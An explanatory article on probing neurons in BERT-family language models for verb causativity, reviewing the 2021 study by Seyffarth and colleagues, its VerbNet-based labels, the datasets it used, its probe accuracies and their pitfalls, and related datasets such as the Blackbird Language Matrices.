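# Probing individual neurons for causativity and other semantic properties of sentences

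## What causativity is and what it means to look for it in neurons

A sentence is causative when its verb describes one event bringing about another. "Kim broke the window" is causative because Kim did something that made the window go from whole to broken. "Kim ate an apple" is noncausative, at least on the analysis most linguists now use, because it describes something Kim did without presenting it as the cause of a further event. Linguists have studied this distinction for decades as part of the meaning of verbs. More recently, computational linguists have asked whether language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) represent it internally, and whether particular neurons, the individual units of the network, represent it.

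*Implicit representations of event properties within contextual language models* (Seyffarth, Samih and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair of sentences to introduce the problem, which is that the two look alike. Each consists of a subject, a past-tense verb, an article and a noun, in that order, and neither verb has an ending that marks causation. Many other languages do mark it. *Semantic and contextual constraints on the causative alternation in English* (Kim, Lee and Cho, 2025) gives examples from the typologist Martin Haspelmath: Georgian adds material to the verb "cook" when somebody cooks something, Polish adds the word "się" to "break" when something merely breaks, and Japanese has one ending for people gathering and another for gathering things. English uses "break" both when somebody breaks something and when something merely breaks.

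English has some overt signs of causativity. In "Antonia made the vase break", the word "made" expresses the causing. Linguists also sometimes treat certain suffixes as causative, such as the "-en" of "thicken" and the "-ify" of "solidify", which Levin and Rappaport Hovav (1994) discuss at length in *A preliminary analysis of causative verbs in English*. But these suffixes do not determine whether a given sentence is causative, since "thickened" is causative in "John thickened the sauce" but not in "The sauce thickened".

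### Two events in one verb

The standard way of writing down the difference goes back to the linguist David Dowty, whose 1979 analysis Seyffarth and colleagues adopt. Dowty gave causative verbs the form [φ CAUSE ψ], where φ and ψ each stand for a whole sentence and CAUSE connects them, much as "and" connects two sentences. "John killed Bill" has one verb and looks like one statement. In Dowty's notation it comes apart into two:

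(John does something) CAUSE (BECOME (not (Bill is alive)))

The part before CAUSE is the causing event, which the sentence leaves almost entirely unspecified, so John may have used poison or a car. The part after CAUSE is the result. According to Osswald (2021), in *Activities, Accomplishments and Causation*, "BECOME φ" is true of a stretch of time if φ is false at its start and true at its end. So Bill is alive when the event begins and not alive when it ends. "Kim broke the window" works the same way, with "the window is broken" as the resulting state.

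Sentences like "Kim ate an apple" make it hard to say what counts as causation, because the apple is gone by the end and Kim's eating is the reason. Osswald traces how an early version of Role and Reference Grammar, a theory of how sentence structure relates to meaning, borrowed Dowty's system and analysed "Adam ate an apple" as an eating event that CAUSES the apple to become consumed. In 1997, Robert Van Valin and Randy LaPolla replaced CAUSE in this analysis with a connective that means only "and then". They did so because it is hard to paraphrase the sentence naturally with "cause", and because languages that have causative endings do not use them in sentences of this kind.

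Those are decent reasons, and the second is evidence from outside English. Still, the history matters for anyone who wants to find causativity inside a machine, because the line between causative and noncausative sentences depends partly on a choice of theory. A researcher who trains a classifier on labelled sentences teaches it one way of drawing that line. "Eat" is not the only difficult case. Levin and Rappaport Hovav note that even the textbook example, the definition of "kill" as "cause to die", is controversial.

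### Verbs that go both ways

The verb alone doesn't always determine whether a sentence is causative. For some verbs it nearly does. Seyffarth and colleagues give "refresh" as a verb that is always causative and "prefer" as one that never is. But "open" can be used either way. "He opened the pack" is causative, while "The console opens" describes only the change, and no one in the sentence brings it about.

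Linguists call this pattern the causative-inchoative alternation ("inchoative" means that the sentence describes a state coming about). An alternating verb has a transitive use, with an object, that means roughly "cause to" do what the intransitive use describes. "Antonia broke the vase" means roughly that Antonia caused the vase to break. The object of the transitive sentence becomes the subject of the intransitive one. "Bake", "close", "freeze", "melt", "roll" and "widen" also alternate this way.

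A verb can have both transitive and intransitive uses without alternating in this sense. "Terry ate her lunch" can be shortened to "Terry ate", but Terry does the eating in both. *Computing the Semantics of Verb Alternations* (Seyffarth, 2025) shows the contrast with "Queequeg eats", which is acceptable, "The soup eats", which is not, and "The window breaks", which is acceptable even though the window is what ends up broken. When "break" is used intransitively, the causer is dropped and the thing that changes becomes the subject.

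The reverse inference also fails, because a verb can be causative without alternating. "The terrorist killed the politician" has no counterpart "The politician killed" meaning that the politician died, and "The bread cut" cannot mean that the bread came to be cut. Even a verb that alternates may not do so with every object. We can say that someone broke a promise, but not that the promise broke. Similarly, the wind can clear the sky and the sky can clear, but Kim and colleagues point out, following earlier work, that a table does not "clear" when a waiter clears it.

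Alternating verbs are the most informative test of whether neurons encode causativity. A classifier could label "Kim broke the window" correctly just by recognising the word "broke". But recognising the verb isn't enough to label both "He opened the pack" and "The console opens", because the same verb is causative in the first sentence and not in the second. The classifier also has to use information from the rest of the sentence.

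But that something need not be causation. Kim and colleagues examined 3,864 uses of 135 alternating verbs in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts and speech. They found that English speakers mostly use the causative form when the context supplies an identifiable agent, and the noncausative form when the cause is vague and is not an agent. A neuron that responded to agents would therefore look quite good at detecting causativity among alternating verbs. "Kim ate an apple" is a useful check on such a neuron because it has an agent but no causation in the relevant sense.

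### Causative verbs and the word "because"

Causativity is easy to confuse with causal relations between clauses, which have a larger literature in language technology. In "We don't have much time, so let's move quickly", "so" links a reason to a proposal, but neither "have" nor "move" is causative as used there. "Kim ate an apple because she was hungry" expresses a cause and an effect, but the verb "ate" is still noncausative.

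*The BECauSE Corpus 2.0* (Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell, 2017) annotates texts for this second kind of causal language. Annotators marked each connective, such as "because of", and the stretches of text that give the cause and the effect. The guidelines exclude verbs such as "kill" and "convince", whose meanings include the means or the result of the causation. Those verbs are central to the study of causativity. A neuron that responded to "because" would therefore be of interest to Dunietz and colleagues but largely irrelevant here.

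Constructions with "make", which express causation through a separate verb, fall in between. According to Levin and Rappaport Hovav, "Antonia broke the vase" requires fairly direct causation, while "Antonia made the vase break" also allows indirect causation. The work on causativity neurons concerns causation that is part of the verb's own meaning.

### From a sentence to 9,984 numbers

BERT, the model that appears most often in this line of research, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Its developers at Google trained it mainly to fill in hidden words in sentences, and also to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. They did not label any sentences as causative. If BERT represents the distinction at all, it does so because the distinction helped with those tasks or was a by-product of learning something else that did.

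BERT first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding layer assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard "base" version of BERT). The vectors then pass through twelve blocks in sequence. In each block, a step called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The output of each block is called a layer, and it consists of one new vector of the same length for each token.

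Attention adds context to a word's vector. The word "broke" has the same stored vector in "Kim broke the window" and "The window broke", apart from an adjustment for its position. After the first block, the two vectors differ further because attention has mixed in information from different neighbouring words, and later blocks can build on that difference.

BERT produces a vector for each token, but representing a whole sentence takes a single vector. BERT adds a special token, [CLS], to every input. The token stands for no word, but attention feeds information from the words into its vector, and developers who adapt BERT to classify sentences normally train it to make its decision from that vector. Researchers therefore often use the [CLS] vector as the sentence representation. Until BERT is trained on a sentence-level task, however, nothing has made the [CLS] vector a good summary of the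 sentence. Seyffarth and colleagues therefore first trained their models further to classify sentences by sentiment. They mention averaging the vectors of all the words as an alternative, but did not explore it.

In their study, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, such as the 300th number in the [CLS] vector after the eighth block. Its activation is its value for a given sentence. This usage fits a broader definition. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any network component. Some later studies use the word only for a hidden unit inside the feed-forward network, which is not part of the layer's output vector.

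The twelve blocks and the embedding layer make thirteen layers of 768 neurons each, or 9,984 neurons per sentence. The 768 neurons in the embedding layer cannot help a classifier tell sentences apart, because attention has not yet run and the [CLS] vector is the same for every sentence. That leaves 9,216 neurons that could encode causativity.

To find out whether it is there, researchers train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts a property of the sentence, while the language model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant:

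score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉₉₈₄a₉₉₈₄ + b

A positive score means "causative" and a negative one "noncausative". Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that the scores match the labels on a set of example sentences as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

### The 2021 study and the questions it raises

Esther Seyffarth, Younes Samih and Laura Kallmeyer of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf carried out the study with Hassan Sajjad of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, who later co-wrote the survey just mentioned. They observed that "Kim broke the window" and "Kim ate an apple" share almost no words, so most of their activations will differ regardless of causativity. They wanted to know whether causative sentences share some pattern of activation whatever they are about. They examined BERT and two related models, DistilBERT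 and XLNet. DistilBERT is a smaller model with six blocks, which its developers trained to imitate BERT. XLNet has the same dimensions as BERT, and so the same 9,984 neurons, but its developers trained it to predict words in varying orders. For each model, the team collected sentences with labels derived from a dictionary of verb classes, and trained linear probes on all the layers together, on each layer separately, and on selected neurons.

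Their subtitle speaks of "causativity neurons", and three separate questions lie behind that phrase.

One question is whether the property can be read from the activations at all. If a linear probe does no better than guessing, this suggests that the information is absent but doesn't prove it, since a more flexible classifier might find a pattern that the linear probe missed. High accuracy suggests that the information is present, though the probe may have just memorised which verbs go with which label. How strong this evidence is depends on the sentences and on what else could have produced the same score.

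Another question is whether the property is concentrated in particular neurons. A probe can succeed with 9,984 inputs because a few are very informative or because thousands are each slightly informative. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which individually represent a single concept, from group neurons, which represent it only in combination. In the strong sense, a "causativity neuron" would be a focused neuron whose value separates causative from noncausative sentences across verbs and topics. In a weaker sense, the phrase covers any subset of neurons that lets a probe do about as well as it does with all of them. The weaker sense is much easier to satisfy, particularly if the subset is large and the network stores the same information many times.

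The last question is whether the model uses those neurons. The probe is a separate classifier trained by researchers, so its success shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether anything in BERT's own computation depends on it. Sajjad and colleagues likewise note that methods for finding neurons where a concept is encoded do not by themselves reveal how much those neurons matter to the model's predictions. Finding out requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes what happens to the output. For causativity, it is not obvious which output to observe, because BERT predicts missing words and does not label sentences as causative. A researcher would first have to find predictions that should differ when the sentence describes one event causing another.

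## Turning causativity into labelled sentences

Training a probe for causativity requires thousands of sentences labelled "causative" or "noncausative". Seyffarth and colleagues labelled verbs instead of individual sentences, and gave each sentence the label of its verb. If the verb alternates, the label also depended on whether the sentence had an object. This gave them three sets of 50,000 sentences with little manual work, but it also meant that a probe could get the labels right without detecting causation.

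### From a dictionary to lists of verbs

The labels come from VerbNet 3.3, an online dictionary that groups English verbs into classes with shared meanings and sentence patterns. For each class, VerbNet lists the patterns, called frames, and describes the event each one expresses. The team looked at the basic transitive frames, which consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, as in "Kim broke the window". They labelled a class causative if VerbNet associates causation with all of these frames, and noncausative if it associates causation with none. They excluded mixed classes. Two trained linguists then removed ambiguous verbs and other borderline cases, leaving 2,157 causative verbs and 617 noncausative ones.

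The alternating verbs form a separate list. VerbNet has no tag for the causative-inchoative alternation, so the team took verbs whose transitive frame is marked "Causative" and whose intransitive frame is marked "Inchoative". Seyffarth and Kallmeyer (2020) had already used this method on the same version of VerbNet in *Corpus-based Identification of Verbs Participating in Verb Alternations*. They found nine classes with 465 verbs, of which 331 occurred both with and without an object in their corpus.

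Their main aim was to find alternating verbs that VerbNet misses. They trained a classifier on corpus statistics, such as whether a verb's objects resemble its intransitive subjects, and two annotators then examined the classifier's 40 highest-scoring new candidates in each round. The annotators agreed on 13 new alternating verbs, including "merge", "spill", "spin" and "start", and another 22 were accepted by only one of them. The classifier matched the provisional labels for about 67% of verbs, compared with 50% for guessing, so automatic methods can't yet replace VerbNet. But VerbNet's gaps can cause labelling errors. If a verb like "spill" stayed on the always-causative list, "The milk spilled" would be wrongly labelled "causative".

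### Three sets of sentences

The sentences come from ENCOW, a collection of English web text with about 9.6 billion tokens. A program called MaltParser had already analysed the grammar of each sentence, so the team could search for sentences whose main verb was on one of their lists. They built three datasets:

| Dataset | Causative example | Noncausative example |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive, exactly five tokens | "The answer surprised me." | "It contains no surprises." |
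| Transitive, 5 to 20 tokens | "This affects the calculation." | "I envy you in that respect!" |
| Transitive and intransitive, 5 to 20 tokens, with alternating verbs added | "He opened the pack." | "The main console opens." |

Punctuation marks count as tokens here. Each dataset has 40,000 sentences for training, 5,000 for development (checking choices along the way) and 5,000 for testing, and half of each portion is causative. All sentences in the first dataset have the same length and basic structure, so neither predicts the label.

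The team balanced the labels but sampled sentences without regard to verb frequency, so a few common verbs dominate. Based on the error rates reported for individual verbs, "have" is the main verb in 539 of the third dataset's test sentences and "be" in 185. Together they account for 29% of the noncausative half.

Alternating verbs, by contrast, are scarce. Applying the same kind of arithmetic to the accuracies for each type of verb gives about 525 test sentences with an alternating verb, about 409 causative and 116 noncausative. "Open" appears 25 times as a causative verb and six times as a noncausative one. Noncausative sentences with alternating verbs, such as "The main console opens", best test whether a probe uses information beyond the verb, but they make up only roughly 2% of the test. A probe could get every one of them wrong and lose only about two percentage points of overall accuracy.

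### Where the labels go wrong

Seyffarth and colleagues examined the verbs for which their probes' predictions most often differed from the labels, and found that the differences were often due to problems with the labels.

Some labelling errors come from the parser. "Sound" is on the causative list because people can sound the bells, but the dataset also contains "that sounds so scary !!!", where MaltParser wrongly identified a direct object. In "people take for granted what tax money brings", the parser identified "brings" as the main verb, so the sentence was labelled causative. The probes tended to classify sentences of this kind as noncausative, which is correct for "take for granted".

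Other errors arise because the lists don't distinguish between senses of a verb. VerbNet puts "face" in a class with "target" and "combat", so "older mums face similar risks" is labelled causative. As Seyffarth and colleagues point out, human annotators might well disagree, since the mothers aren't doing anything to the risks. Conversely, "represent" is on the noncausative list, but the team thought "causative" might be appropriate when somebody represents others in a legal or political sense.

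"Have" and "be" also cause problems, because they often serve as auxiliaries or combine with a noun that carries most of the meaning. One sentence in the data begins "hi we have just moved house", and the parser took a form of "have" as its main verb instead of "moved". Another begins "we had a small cup made up" and is labelled "noncausative", although it describes people getting somebody to make a cup, which is causation by any ordinary standard.

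Seyffarth and colleagues concluded from cases like these that the probes probably identified causativity better than their scores suggest. This is plausible for the sentences they discuss. But they looked for bad labels where the probe and the label disagreed, and a probe can also agree with a bad label, which wrongly raises its score.

The verb "sound" shows how wrong labels could raise a probe's score. The first dataset has 50 test sentences with this verb, all labelled causative, and the output of the probe trained on BERT differed from the label only once. The team say that the verb often appears in the "sounds scary" sense, which isn't causative. If a good share of the 50 are of that kind, the probe labelled them causative because it had learned which label goes with "sound", and those answers were counted as correct. Wrong labels can therefore raise or lower the score, and the published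 error analysis doesn't show which effect is larger.

To find out, human annotators would have to label a random sample of the test sentences, including those where the probe and the VerbNet label agree, without seeing the label or the probe's answer. They should also say whether the marked word is the main verb, so that parsing errors can be separated from disagreements about meaning. If the probe's accuracy is near 85%, a sample of 500 sentences would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

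However, the annotators may disagree. Seyffarth and Kallmeyer asked two people to judge from corpus sentences whether a verb's transitive subjects had a causative impact on their objects, and whether its intransitive subjects underwent a change. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 in one run and 0.50 in another (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues report agreement above 0.80, but they asked narrower questions, such as whether the causer acted intentionally, and first removed unsuitable sentences by hand.

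A newer parser, as Seyffarth and colleagues suggest, would only partly help. Kim and colleagues used one called Stanza and still found many passives, such as "The door was opened", among their supposedly noncausative sentences. They also removed sentences like "She broke her leg", because the subject isn't the cause. No parser would detect this, since the sentence has the same grammar as "She broke her pencil". The 2021 study's rule would label "She broke her leg" as "causative", because "break" alternates and the sentence has an object.

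### What a probe could learn instead

Even if every label were correct, a probe could predict them from something other than causation.

In the first two datasets, the verb determines the label. "Surprise" is always causative and "contain" never is, so a probe that has memorised each verb's label can label every sentence correctly. Seyffarth and colleagues kept the test sentences out of the training data, but some test verbs also occur in training. Since the aim was to detect causativity whatever the verb, the most relevant figure would be accuracy on unseen verbs alone, which they don't report. A control task, explained in the next section, measures memorisation less directly.

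Accuracy on unseen verbs would still need careful interpretation, because VerbNet labels whole classes and the verbs in a class resemble each other. A probe trained on "surprise" may label "frighten" correctly because BERT represents the two verbs similarly. Such generalisation might extend only to verbs of emotion.

The third dataset is meant to prevent such shortcuts. It includes alternating verbs, so a probe cannot rely on the verb alone. Seyffarth and colleagues argue that a probe cannot rely on transitivity alone either, because the dataset also contains "Everything about them intimidates", which is causative but has no object. Both points are correct, but a probe can combine the two cues by identifying which list the verb is on and, if the verb alternates, checking for an object. This procedure reproduces every label because the researchers assigned the labels in the same way.

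Among the alternating verbs, the second step alone determines the label, so every sentence with an object is causative and every sentence without one is noncausative. A neuron that responded to direct objects would separate "He opened the pack" from "The main console opens", and this part of the data could not distinguish it from a neuron that responded to causation.

An earlier paper by the same lead author, Seyffarth's *Identifying Participation of Individual Verbs or VerbNet Classes in the Causative Alternation* (2019), explains why an object is a poor sign of causation. It compares eight methods for identifying alternating verbs. Verbs with optional objects, like "eat", can mislead such methods, and the results depended heavily on which verbs were used for comparison. On 300 frequent verbs from VerbNet, a method that compared a verb's objects with its intransitive subjects reached an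 F1 score of 0.79, and one based on the ratio of transitive to intransitive uses reached 0.60. (F1 combines the share of the right verbs that a method finds with the share of its finds that are right, and 1 is perfect.) When the task was to separate alternating verbs from verbs with optional objects on Levin's lists, the ratio method did better, with 0.75 against 0.55. A causativity score is likely to depend on the choice of noncausative examples in the same way.

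### A set that separates the cues

A better dataset would make each shortcut fail. To stop a probe from using the object, it needs equal numbers of four kinds of sentence:

| | Causative | Noncausative |
|---|---|---|
| With an object | "Kim broke the window." | "Kim ate an apple." |
| Without an object | "Everything about them intimidates." | "The window broke." |

A probe that only checks for an object would then be right half the time, no better than guessing. Causative sentences without an object are the hardest to collect, because their verbs must describe causation without taking one. Passives can help, since "The window was broken by Kim" is causative but has no direct object. The dataset would then also need non-causative passives like "The apple was eaten by Kim", or a probe could predict the label from the passive form alone.

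Minimal pairs control for the verb. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible apart from the property under study, as in "Kim opened the door" and "The door opened". A probe that only detects "open" will give both sentences the same label and get one of them wrong. These pairs still differ in whether they have an object and an agent, so they are most useful alongside the other kinds of sentence in the table.

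Test verbs should also be absent from training, and holding out entire VerbNet classes would be safer. One can go further and invent verbs. *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) adds invented verbs to BERT's vocabulary and presents them in pairs of simple frames, one with an object and one without. The pairs follow Levin's example, in which Janet can break or forfeit a cup, but "The cup forfeited" is unacceptable, unlike "The cup broke". No existing list of verbs includes an invented one, so a probe could label it only from the sentences in which it has appeared.

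Some of the material for real verbs already exists. Seyffarth's 2019 study drew 454 verbs from VerbNet that occur with and without an object but do not alternate, and these could supply many noncausative sentences of both kinds. *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* (2018), by Katharina Kann and colleagues, introduced LaVA, a dataset that records which sentence frames each of 515 verbs allows. It distinguishes verbs like "drop", which have both causative and inchoative uses, from verbs like "blow", which it lists as having only the causative use. A companion dataset, FAVA, has 9,413 partly machine-generated sentences with human judgments of whether each is grammatical.

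Those judgments are about whether a sentence is acceptable English, not whether it is causative, so someone would still have to add causativity labels. Resources like these also need checking. *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (2022) reports that Kann and colleagues seem to have swapped the positive and negative counts for two of LaVA's other alternations, and that the mistake carried over into their results.

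### The Blackbird Language Matrices

*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest thing to such a dataset, a collection of puzzles modelled on the visual pattern tests used to measure intelligence. Each puzzle gives seven sentences that follow a pattern, and the solver chooses the eighth from a set of candidates.

The sentences in the causative puzzle come in pairs that differ only in their final phrase. In the example for "break", the first pair is "The witch breaks an oath within seconds" and "The witch breaks an oath by chance". The second pair is passive and mentions the witch, and the third is passive and omits her. The seventh sentence is "An oath breaks within seconds", so the correct eighth is "An oath breaks by chance". Each of the seven wrong answers has a specific fault. For example, "The witch breaks by chance" has the right grammatical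 pattern but the wrong participant as its subject.

A matching puzzle uses verbs with optional objects, such as "paint". Its first six sentences follow the same patterns as those in the other puzzle, but the seventh has the agent as its subject, as in "The artist paints". The candidate answers in both puzzles have the same eight patterns, but the correct pattern in one is a mistake in the other. Both correct answers lack an object, so a solver cannot use transitivity to choose between them. It has to work out whether the subject is the participant that acts or the one that changes, which the 2021 datasets never require.

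Merlo and colleagues took 30 English verbs of each kind from Levin's classes. They used BERT to suggest nouns for gaps in phrases like "she broke the …" and picked suitable ones by hand. For each kind of verb they made 9,000 puzzles in three equal groups. The first group repeats the same words throughout a puzzle, the second varies them a little, and the third varies nearly all of them. The variation matters because a solver can complete a puzzle in the first group by copying the seventh sentence and changing its ending.

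To test what language models represent, Merlo and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose answers from sentence vectors produced by Electra, a relative of BERT, or by OpenAI's first GPT model. They describe its results on the change-of-state verbs as already good. A second system, which first compresses each sentence to five numbers, made noticeably fewer errors. In both systems, the most common mistake in English was to choose a sentence like "The student broke" over "The vase broke", which has the same grammatical pattern but the correct participant as its subject. Merlo and colleagues relate this to a preference for treating the first noun as the agent, which people also have. A probe with the same weakness could still do well on the alternating verbs in the 2021 data, where the grammatical pattern alone determines the label.

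In a separate test, a system had to pick, from eight sentences, the one with the same structure as a given sentence. It reached an F1 score of 0.909 on the English change-of-state data, so the sentence vectors contain information about phrases and voice. But changing one of the five numbers in the compressed version made the system confuse agents with the things they change, and some active sentences with passive ones. The two kinds of information were at least partly mixed together, so a neuron for only one of them may be hard to find.

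The puzzles don't meet all the requirements above. Merlo and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by puzzle rather than by verb. With only 30 verbs of each kind, the test verbs almost certainly appeared in training too. Active sentences without an object are noncausative in both versions, so the puzzles include no causative sentences like "Everything about them intimidates".

Some of the English is also doubtful, even though two native or near-native speakers checked the dataset. The correct answer in the published example is "An oath breaks by chance", but "The promise broke" is not acceptable English. In a related set with verbs like "roll", two raters scored how much sense each sentence made on a scale from 1 to 5, and both gave lower average scores to the intransitive sentences. The largest gap was 3.55 against 4.19, and both raters gave "The numbers rolled into a pillow"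 a 1. If the noncausative sentences are also the stranger ones, a neuron that responds to strange sentences will look like a causativity neuron, so the two groups need to be matched for plausibility before training a probe.

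## Training a probe and reading its accuracy

Seyffarth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and XLNet (trained them further) on sentiment before taking the [CLS] vectors for their probes. For this training they used film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, labelled by how positive or negative they are. The results therefore describe the fine-tuned models, and the original models may differ.

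Some of the probe's success may come from fine-tuning the models to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Many causative verbs describe producing an emotion, such as "surprise", "frighten" and "intimidate", and passing information about such words to the [CLS] vector helps a model classify reviews. Running the same probe on the models before fine-tuning would show how much the fine-tuning contributes, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

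### Alternatives to the [CLS] vector

One alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) does at every layer. Averaging requires no fine-tuning, but it makes individual words easy to detect. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probes Llama-3-8B, a larger and newer model, for concepts such as ambition. A probe that reads only the last token's embedding should fail, since one word without context can't convey the concept. But averaging the vectors was enough to detect concepts in texts of a few sentences, much as counting how often each word appears would be. A probe for causativity could similarly detect "surprised" in an average of the embeddings, before the model has processed the sentence.

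Another option is to read the verb's own vector. *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models*, by Proietti, Lebani and Lenci, does this with four models, including the large version of BERT. They trained a linear mapping from the verb's vector to human ratings of its subject or object on 14 properties, such as whether the subject caused the event or changed state. For BERT, the predicted ratings correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.51 for subjects and 0.40 for objects. When random numbers replaced the vectors, the correlation was about zero.

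They then applied the mapping to 50 alternating verbs, each in one transitive and one intransitive sentence, such as "Jennifer baked the potatoes" and "The potatoes baked". In all four models, the average predictions for causing the event, intending it and being aware of it were higher for the transitive subjects. The intransitive subjects tended to score higher on changing state, but this difference was weaker. Change of state was also the hardest property to predict for objects. The results are mixed and are averages over a small set, but they compare two uses of the same verb, which the 2021 datasets rarely do.

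### Accuracy with all the neurons

The probe converts each sentence's score into a probability:

P(causative) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive scores give probabilities near 1. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the following quantity over all the training sentences:

loss = −Σ log P(correct label)

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that sentence adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and training changes the weights to reduce them.

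With all the neurons as input, the probes of Seyffarth and colleagues labelled these percentages of the test sentences correctly:

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive, exactly five tokens | 95.24 | 93.34 | 90.92 |
| Transitive, 5 to 20 tokens | 89.48 | 87.28 | 88.84 |
| Transitive and intransitive, with alternating verbs | 85.28 | 83.96 | 86.00 |

All nine scores are far above the 50% that guessing would give. The team expected the decline from the first dataset to the third. Longer sentences are more likely to contain conjunctions and subordinate clauses, which may make the main verb harder for the probe to pick out, and the third dataset adds verbs that occur with both labels.

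The differences between models are less informative. With 5,000 test sentences, the margin of error for a score near 85% is about one percentage point either way, so XLNet's lead on the third dataset could easily be due to chance. XLNet's probe does differ in the kind of mistakes it makes. On the first dataset, it correctly classified 98.84% of the causative sentences but only 84.12% of the noncausative ones, so it was biased towards the causative label.

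### Accuracy layer by layer

The team also trained a separate probe on each layer. Accuracy was close to chance at the embedding layer, highest in the upper layers and slightly lower at the last one. For XLNet, it also dipped slightly in the middle layers. Seyffarth and colleagues conclude that the higher layers represent causativity best, as earlier studies had found for syntax. They attribute the final drop to the last layer, which they say is specialised for the model's training objective. After fine-tuning, that objective would include sentiment.

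The [CLS] embedding is the same for every sentence, so a probe trained on it would score 50% on any balanced test set, whatever the property. The result at the embedding layer therefore doesn't support their further conclusion that this layer contains no information about causativity. The embedding of "surprised" might already contain everything a probe needs to label "The answer surprised me", and this experiment couldn't detect it.

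The rise in accuracy at later layers is also hard to interpret, because the model may have computed whether the verb is causative before that information reached [CLS]. Suppose that BERT's vector for the verb distinguishes causative from noncausative uses after the third block, but attention doesn't pass this information to [CLS] until the eighth. A probe on [CLS] will then start to succeed at the eighth layer, five blocks after the model computed the distinction.

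Probing the verb's vector at every layer as well would help separate these possibilities. *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* used both word and sentence vectors, and middle-to-upper layers consistently did better than lower ones. This suggests that the pattern isn't due to [CLS] alone. However, that study tested whether a verb can alternate, not whether a particular use of it is causative.

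A late rise also appears in a model with no [CLS] token. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested Phi-2, a 32-layer model, on 1,520 sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and the same sentence ending in "sunlight". The probe distinguished sensible from nonsensical endings reliably only in layers 18 to 30. In layer 22, where it did best, it gave the nonsensical sentence the higher score in about 72% of random pairs of one sensible and one nonsensical sentence. But the probe read only one number per layer, the average of all the activations, so it may have missed information in earlier layers.

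A high score in the upper layers could also mean that [CLS] has received the verb's identity and the probe is recalling the label it learned for that verb. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed the vectors of individual words in 25 models, including BERT, and found that a word's identity was easiest to read in the early layers and became harder to read later. The order may be reversed for [CLS], because its vector starts with no information about the verb and receives it only through attention.

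### The scores for alternating verbs

If probes rely on the verb's identity, they should struggle with alternating verbs, which have no fixed label. Seyffarth and colleagues report accuracy for these verbs separately. The first three rows of this table are their figures, and the last two are calculated from them:

| Alternating verbs | BERT | DistilBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative uses | 89.73 | 84.35 | 94.87 |
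| Noncausative uses | 52.59 | 43.97 | 41.38 |
| All uses | 81.52 | 75.43 | 83.05 |
| Always answering "causative" | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.2 | 64.2 | 68.1 |

BERT's 81.52% is not far below its score on the whole dataset, but most of the alternating verbs in the test are causative. If *p* is the causative share, then

89.73*p* + 52.59(1 − *p*) = 81.52

which gives *p* = 0.779. The figures for the other two models imply the same share. Someone who answered "causative" every time, without reading the sentences, would therefore score about 77.9%. On roughly 525 sentences, BERT's probe gets only about 19 more right than this, and XLNet's about 27 more. DistilBERT's gets about 13 fewer.

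Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on causative and noncausative uses, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%. BERT's probe scores 71%, so it distinguishes the two kinds of use to some extent. It labels 90% of the causative uses and 47% of the noncausative ones as causative. Some of this difference could come from the verbs themselves, since some alternating verbs usually have an object and others usually don't. The rest could come from detecting the object, because in this dataset an alternating verb is labeled causative exactly when it has an object.

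BERT's probe mislabels three of the 25 causative uses of "open" and four of the six noncausative uses. It gets 24 of 31 right, one fewer than if it had always answered "causative", although this is a very small sample. The team singled out "open" because the probes often got it wrong, so they must do better on some other verbs.

Seyffarth and colleagues suggest that scores on noncausative uses may be low because the dataset contains few of them, not because they are especially difficult. This is plausible, since training minimises the total loss and mistakes on a rare class add little to it. If the training set has the same proportions as the test set, only about 930 of its 40,000 sentences are noncausative uses of alternating verbs, compared with about 3,300 causative ones. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how to handle unequal classes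 among several choices that can change a probe's results.

However, a probe that had found a pattern common to all noncausative sentences would not need many examples of "open", because it could learn the pattern from other sentences, including intransitive ones such as "A total of 24 people attended". So if sparse examples explain the scores, the probe probably learned the verbs partly one by one. Retraining it with equal numbers of both uses would show whether the scores recover, and then testing it on unseen alternating verbs would show whether the improvement extends beyond the training verbs.

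### Control tasks

The probe could also reach high accuracy on the other verbs by learning them one by one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads a word's vector and labels the word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. The control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always be labeled an adjective, whatever its role.

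These labels follow no rule of English, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can do no better than chance on words that were missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as follows:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

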